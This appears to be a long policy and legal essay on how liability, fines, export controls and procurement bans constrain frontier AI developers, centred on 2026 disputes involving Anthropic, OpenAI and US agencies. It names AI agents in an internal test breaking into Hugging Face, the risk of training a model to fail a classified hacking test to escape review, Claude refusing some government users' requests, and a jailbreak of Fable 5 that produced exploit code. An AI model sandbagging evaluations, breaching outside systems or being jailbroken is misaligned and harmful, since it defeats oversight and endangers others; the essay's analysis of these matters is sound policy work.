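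Business losses from a safety incident may also fall on companies that didn't cause it. Anthropic tells investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could affect its own business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). If the whole industry shares the damage, the developer that caused it bears only part of the cost.

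### When the harm is larger than the company

Raising the penalty stops working once the company cannot pay it. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. An electric utility worth $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage and spend too little on its safety. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from that of offenders who escape detection. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but only up to what the offender can pay.

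If the chance of punishment were 2%, offsetting the $500 million gain would take an immediate penalty of $25 billion. Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to Dina. It could pay more by selling new shares if investors still thought the company had a future, but after a disaster they might not. Victims would also have to compete with other creditors, and Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months.

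How the problem affects the care a company takes depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. For example, a developer might be able to pay at most $20 billion and have a model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. A precaution costing $150 million would halve that chance.

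The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents $1 billion in expected harm. Under strict liability, however, it reduces the developer's expected payment by only $100 million, from 1% to 0.5% of $20 billion, so the developer does not take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the developer's liability entirely, which saves it an expected $200 million, more than the precaution costs.

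Shavell therefore finds that when injurers have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, their incentive to take care weakens less under negligence than under strict liability. This complicates the argument that AI developers should be liable without proof of fault. The main attraction of strict liability is that victims don't have to show what a reasonable developer would have done, which is hard when the developer has most of the evidence. Claims are then more likely to succeed, which raises p. Strict liability also makes developers pay for harm that remains after reasonable precautions, which gives them a reason to consider whether to build the model at all.

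These advantages matter most for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, such as damage to another company's servers. For catastrophes, a negligence rule may lead developers to take more care, but only if courts can identify the right precautions. Neither rule could do much about the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic describes in its filing, because there might be no one left to bring or face a lawsuit.

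Compulsory insurance could help because the developer would pay for the risk in advance, through its premiums. This works if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is and charge accordingly. If it can't, full insurance makes things worse, because the developer's premium stays the same whatever it does and the insurer pays for any accident. In Shavell's example, an insurer can easily check that a company has installed a safety device but not how well it trains the operators of a nuclear plant. Similarly, an insurer might confirm that a test environment has no internet connection but know little about how seriously the developer's staff take a warning.

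Anthropic says that a single insurer or even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. A law requiring full insurance might then amount to a ban, while a law requiring less would leave the largest harms uninsured. Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this can undesirably keep out companies with few assets. A start-up might be able to pay for the average harm it causes but not for the worst case, and excluding it would protect the largest developers from competition.

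Shavell's 1986 paper also suggests making other parties liable if they have assets of their own and some control over the company. For AI, the obvious candidates are the cloud companies, which are far richer than the developers that rent from them. The remaining options are criminal penalties and direct regulation of safety. Regulation works regardless of what the developer can pay, but how well it works depends on how well officials understand which precautions to require.

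### What happens when governments punish companies

Research on corporate crime gives limited support to the idea that punishment alone deters companies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies in a meta-analysis and sorted them into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Regulatory policy was the only single approach with a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect was inconsistent. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

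*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by members of the same team, searched 41 databases and other sources and calculated 25 average effects. Of these, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. At the company level, the ten cross-sectional correlations between punitive sanctions and compliance averaged 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. The six for combined approaches averaged 0.11, which is statistically significant but small, equivalent to a little over 1% of the variation in offending. For regulatory policy, eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large reduction in offending, while 18 correlations averaged slightly below zero.

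Most of the underlying studies could not rule out other explanations, which is a serious weakness. If inspectors concentrate on the worst offenders, for instance, a simple correlation will make inspections look useless or harmful. The older and less rigorous studies also tended to find stronger deterrence. In *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016), Braithwaite, a criminologist whose work on regulation the 2016 paper draws on, praises that paper's diligence but says the studies behind most of its tests have limits. An evidence map from the research organisation 3ie gives Schell-Busey and colleagues a low confidence rating and Simpson and colleagues a high one.

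These averages don't apply directly to frontier AI. The studies cover offences such as pollution, price-fixing and workplace safety violations, mostly in industries with many companies and established inspectors. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a single release can bring a much larger gain than an ordinary safety violation. Having so few companies also makes close supervision more practical. Thirty-six evaluators at the AI Office might learn a good deal about half a dozen developers. The finding about combined approaches is the most relevant, because developers already face regulators, state lawsuits and private claims at the same time.

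A much smaller experiment raises the possibility that a fine can increase the behaviour it punishes. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

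Lateness at the six centres rose from an average of 8 cases a week to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres abolished the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness still averaged almost 19 cases a week over the last four weeks. At the centres without a fine, lateness fell slightly over the whole period, from 10 cases a week to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, and they may have worried that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as expel the child. Once the fine appeared, they had reason to believe nothing worse would happen. Abolishing the fine did not bring back the earlier uncertainty. The two economists did not expect every fine to work like this, and thought a very large one might have stopped parents from coming late at all.

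The result may also be fragile. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described a similar situation to people in an online survey and found that fines reduced how late participants expected to be. The survey does not refute the original experiment, because its participants only imagined what they would do, while the parents in Haifa really were late. But it does make it risky to generalise about fines from ten day-care centres.

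Unlike the late parents, a frontier developer with a large legal department already knows roughly what the law allows and can't be sure that the state will detect a breach. But a fine may still give the developer information about the penalties it faces. SB 53's maximum is the most a developer would pay under that law for one broken promise in its safety framework. The state's suit against OpenAI under much older laws shows that a developer can face worse than a $1 million fine, which should make developers slower to treat the fine as a price.

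### Why companies might comply anyway

Besides the chance and size of punishment, Becker's model includes a general variable that covers, among other things, a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, so it can account for people who dislike breaking the law. The simple formula for a company omits this variable and therefore leaves out the people Hart described who follow a rule because they accept it.

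Considering only the financial cost of a penalty could be a serious mistake when the company is an AI developer, since many of these companies' staff joined because they worry about safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they come to think the company is betraying its values. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026. The filing also explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of its board.

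A defender of the formula could count a wave of resignations as part of the penalty. That is reasonable if someone estimates the loss before the company decides whether to comply. If analysts add new losses only after seeing a company comply, they can make the formula fit any behaviour, so they can't use it to predict what a company will do.

The clearest evidence that companies have motives other than avoiding penalties comes from cases with no legal penalty, such as the early voluntary safety frameworks and Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Mythos-class model. Concern for safety could explain both, but so could a wish to reassure customers or prevent stricter laws. A company that mainly wants to avoid regulation has less reason to be careful once the regulation has passed, but one that accepts the reasons for a safety rule may follow it even when the fine equals eight minutes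 of revenue.

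## Government orders that stop a model's release

Fines and lawsuits usually come long after a developer has released a model. But in June 2026, the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening by requiring an export licence. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models.

### From the executive order to the end of the controls

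The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

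According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. Under the final order, however, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That disclaimer covers only one section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department kept whatever power export law gave it.

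Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. That night Anthropic switched off both models for all customers but kept its older models available.

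Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

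This is unusually clear evidence of a constraint. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, publicly disagreed with the order and withdrew the model anyway.

### The export licence and the is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally controls a technology by publishing a rule, but it can also impose a licence requirement on one company, privately and immediately, by sending an is-informed letter.

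BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters usually concern sales to particular customers in China and often come before a broader public rule. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world, which the article calls unprecedented.

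Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for a worldwide ban, since most foreign nationals have no connection to those services.

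The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, under the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign under the rule, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does.

Few officials have to agree before such a letter goes out. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. More agencies may therefore have a say in granting a licence than in deciding that a company needs one.

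### Why Americans lost access too

American citizens in the United States lost access even though the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve them. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Anthropic would have had to check each user's citizenship or immigration status, and it had one evening to start. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Brazilian student in Texas has an American address, and an American bank may have hundreds of foreign employees who share its account.

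The order reached much further than its wording because of the records Anthropic kept. HSF Kramer notes that the company later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality next time, Americans may keep their access. That would make a similar order less disruptive at home, and so easier for a government to issue and keep in place. Foreign users would have little say. Semafor reports that European officials and other American allies were already frustrated in June at depending on decisions made in Washington.

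### Weights, outputs and remote use

Whether Lutnick had the authority to do this depends on what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possible exports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: the model's weights, the text it produces, and the use of the model itself.

Export law fits model weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. A Biden administration rule put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A new control on weights would also not have applied to the people Lutnick was worried about, because customers never receive the weights. It would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be the researchers who could fix the safeguards.

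The case for controlling a model's outputs rests on export law's broad definition of "technology," which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be an export. But Lutnick's letter named the models without identifying any dangerous answers or controlled items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and that BIS has said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. To justify a total ban on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users.

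The broadest theory, that remote use counts as an export, appears to be the weakest. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

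The government could reply that remote use lets foreigners copy a model indirectly through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to the reconstruction of ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. Access therefore does not normally count as an export just because someone could laboriously recover the technology from it.

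Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers and has staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that the company argues the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The Act exempts export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show a more serious fault, such as officials exceeding their powers or violating the Constitution.

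Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. Apparently, no court had ruled by early December on whether the order was lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access in November, but its announcement (2026) concerns access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for chips in certain data centres that serve Chinese companies. The licence applies to a physical product, so the rule doesn't settle whether using a model remotely is an export.

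### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's full hacking abilities. The government acted after learning that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Anthropic says the finding came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is also a supplier. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risks itself.

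David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. An unnamed official similarly said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the administration sent the letter only after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause.

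Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

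Anthropic also said a successful bypass might not be dangerous, because it had set Fable's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A user who gets past the filter may therefore reach only harmless material. Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had reached only such material, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic looked at how much the jailbreak gave an attacker beyond what other models already offered, which was very little if its tests were accurate. Officials may have cared more that the filter had failed at all, because a bigger failure would have exposed Mythos-level abilities to hundreds of millions of users. But Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for any model. It argued that if the government recalled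 every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing.

The dispute's outcome does not settle who was right. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. It says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the jailbreak alone does not adequately explain a worldwide recall.

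Semafor reports that officials were also worried that some partners with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China. That would help explain why they restricted foreigners and then began restoring access with a list of approved American institutions. Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. Outsiders can't tell from the letter which of these reasons applied.

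### GPT-5.6 waits

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The previous day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

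OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and that this should not become the long-term default. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch.

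That statement is good evidence that the request changed OpenAI's plans, though Altman made it only after the plans had changed. OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for releasing the model in phases, saying that tests could not capture every way people might use it. It may have wanted a staged release anyway, but not one in which officials approved the first customers.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies.

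### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now controls which models companies may release, when, and to whom. It sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind every later request. The White House replies that the framework is voluntary and that the executive order forbids a mandatory one.

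The table compares the three episodes with what a licensing system would normally involve.

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Framework finished in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to wait | Yes, before giving access to foreign nationals | No | No |
| Public standard for approval | None | None | None |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | Officially, OpenAI | The NSA director decides which models are covered; officially, companies decide on release |
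| Penalty for going ahead | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated | None stated |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days | Up to 30 days of government access |

Anthropic was clearly under a licensing requirement for 18 days. OpenAI faced no such requirement in law, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary path. This is close to a command in Austin's sense, a demand backed by the threat of a sanction.

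"Licensing" suggests a more regular system than the public evidence shows. An ordinary licensing law requires every company to get approval before it acts. Anthropic released Fable 5 without asking permission, and officials intervened only after Amazon's finding. Developers have released many more capable models since July, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, with no public sign of another order against a model. But is-informed letters are private, so outsiders might never know if a company received one and postponed a launch.

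The administration has also kept the framework private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished it by the early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration decided not to publish the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September.

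Secrecy makes even a voluntary scheme hard to follow. Officials have a reason to keep the hacking test classified, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and escape review. That reason does not justify hiding who may take part or how long a review lasts. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that wants to cooperate may not know whether its model is covered, while its largest competitors helped edit the rules.

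An ordinary licensing statute would probably protect developers better than this arrangement does. It would have to specify what officials may consider, and a refused applicant could usually ask for reasons and appeal. OpenAI had no formal refusal to appeal. Sacks had insisted on keeping licensing out of the executive order because he feared that the biggest developers would capture the regulator. The unpublished framework gives those developers a similar advantage.

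### Why Anthropic obeyed within hours

Anthropic thought the order was wrong, and lawyers soon questioned whether it was legal, but the company complied the same evening. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, could take years.

The company could not simply pay the threatened penalty, because a person who wilfully violates the Export Control Reform Act can go to prison for up to 20 years. Any foreigner with an account could have shown that Fable 5 was still answering, so the chance of getting caught, in Becker's terms, was close to one. The only real uncertainty was whether a court would uphold the order, and few executives would risk prison to find out.

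Anthropic could also comply easily. The models ran in data centres that it and a few cloud companies controlled, so its engineers could end access for everyone remotely, and Commerce officials did not need physical access to any machines. If Anthropic had refused, the officials could have tried sending similar letters to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offered the models to customers.

Lutnick did not need a general definition of a dangerous model because he had already decided which company and products to stop. The agencies trying to write such a definition had been given 60 days. His letter named two Anthropic products, which left very little to interpret, and it arrived three days after their release. Customers could go back to the older models they had used the week before. An order to shut down everything Anthropic sold would have cost the company far more and given it a stronger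 reason to fight.

HSF Kramer emphasises that Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. The company was already suing the government over the Pentagon's designation, so it was not simply afraid of going to court. But winning a preliminary injunction might have taken weeks, and Anthropic would have needed the same officials' cooperation for its next model. It offered them earlier access to models, staff to work with government testers and a share of its computing power. Some of this continued work it had been doing for nearly two years, but the promises were broader than before.

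The government also had reasons to settle. Rozenshtein suggests that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. That risk gave Anthropic some bargaining power that a smaller company would not have had.

### Released weights and internal use

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people around the world would already have had copies when the letter came three days later. Lutnick could only have ordered the company to stop offering the file, and he might have lost the legal power to do even that, because the export regulations exclude software that a company has already distributed widely to the public. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exception even for the hosted model.

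An order sent before publication could be much more effective, because putting weights online for anyone to download is a far clearer case of export than having a model answer questions. Officials would have to know that the developer was planning to publish, but they largely left the developers most likely to publish weights out of the framework preview. The developer would also have to be within reach of American law. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the attack demonstration that had alarmed the government, and a letter to Anthropic did not restrict Kimi.

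The order also applied inside Anthropic, but only to its foreign employees. They needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June, while their American colleagues could keep using both models for any purpose, including to help build a successor. Export law controls who receives a technology and places far fewer limits on what an American company does with its own model on its own computers.

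The voluntary framework has a similar gap. It gives the government access to a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners, so a model that a company keeps to itself does not trigger a review. In July, the same month OpenAI received its green light for GPT-5.6, agents from an internal test broke into Hugging Face. Because the test was internal, officials had no launch to delay.

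## Exclusion from customers and distribution channels

The June export order restricted whom Anthropic could serve. A government can also pressure a developer by cutting off its customers and distribution channels. It can stop buying a model, forbid its contractors to use it, or tell app stores and internet providers to block it. Companies that run cloud marketplaces and app stores can also remove a model for their own reasons. The best-documented attempt to pressure a frontier developer this way began in February 2026, more than three months before the export order, when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic change its terms.

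### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract imposed these two limits, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

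In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI could piece together so much about a person. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

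Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He also mentioned doing the opposite and using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. On Austin's theory, Hegseth's demand was plainly a command, because he threatened harm far beyond the loss of the contract. A buyer's threat only to end a contract is harder to classify.

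### The ban and the two designations

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the military. They also supply much of Anthropic's computing power and handle nearly half of its sales, so the announcement threatened far more than the company's defence business.

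The formal designations were narrower. Hegseth signed two on 3 March, under different statutes. Section 3252 of the defence procurement code lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might use it to sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers more kinds of purchase and defines the risk more broadly. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* counts only one earlier order under the 2018 Act, against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis in September 2025.

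Several agencies had already acted on the president's post. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the Treasury and the State Department soon followed. The Pentagon was less consistent. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

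### Two courts disagree

Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, may review designations under the 2018 Act, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco. On 26 March, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation in the San Francisco case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's access to AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

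In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252. The main evidence was the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. Michael had also warned in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation. When Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

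On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

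The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but the two courts disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas and Rao thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Each view has some support in the record. The Pentagon began asking for the term well before the dispute became public, but nobody there seems to have called Anthropic a supply chain risk until afterwards.

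On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major panel decisions that favoured the executive since 2018. The position described below holds unless the court agrees.

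| Who | May they use Claude? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, in its own systems | No | The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force |
| Contractors, on Pentagon work | No | The same designation |
| Contractors, on other work | Yes | Lin struck down Hegseth's wider ban |
| Civilian agencies | Yes, if they choose | Lin blocked the president's order |
| Everyone else in the United States | Yes | The designation doesn't cover them |

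A contractor's Pentagon work is hard to separate from its other work. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the purchasing rule under the 2018 Act bans using a designated product "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if the government never receives the product. A programmer who uses Claude to write code for a Pentagon system may therefore break the rule. Contractors must make reasonable inquiries, report any use within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. Some may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether, which would extend the ban's effect beyond its legal scope.

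### What changed, and for whom

The exclusion has not visibly changed Anthropic's terms. The company kept both limits through the ultimatum, the designations and two lawsuits. It had made its larger concession earlier, when it agreed to drop most of its other restrictions while the Pentagon was still bargaining as an ordinary customer. That doesn't prove bargaining works better than threats, because by February only the two limits Anthropic cared about most were left.

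The narrow exclusion cost little for a company of Anthropic's size. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would take in the full $200 million in a little over a day. The wider ban threatened much larger losses. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures Lin later blocked had stood, it would have lost between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would have fallen by several billion dollars. Over a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin rightly gave little weight to the company's later growth, because her injunction had removed most of the threat by then.

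Rivals gained business, but it is less clear that they changed their terms. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, and Sam Altman said it reflected the same two principles of no mass domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". The January instruction had already required every supplier to accept "any lawful use", so Anthropic's punishment can't have caused that clause. The punishment may still discourage the next company from asking for an exception.

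Replacing Claude also took longer than the orders implied. The Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Its internal deadline for removing Claude fell in early September, but it was still moving classified work off Claude that month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026) reports that civilian agencies, meanwhile, could still buy Claude for $1 per user under a General Services Administration deal that Anthropic extended to 31 October.

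### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

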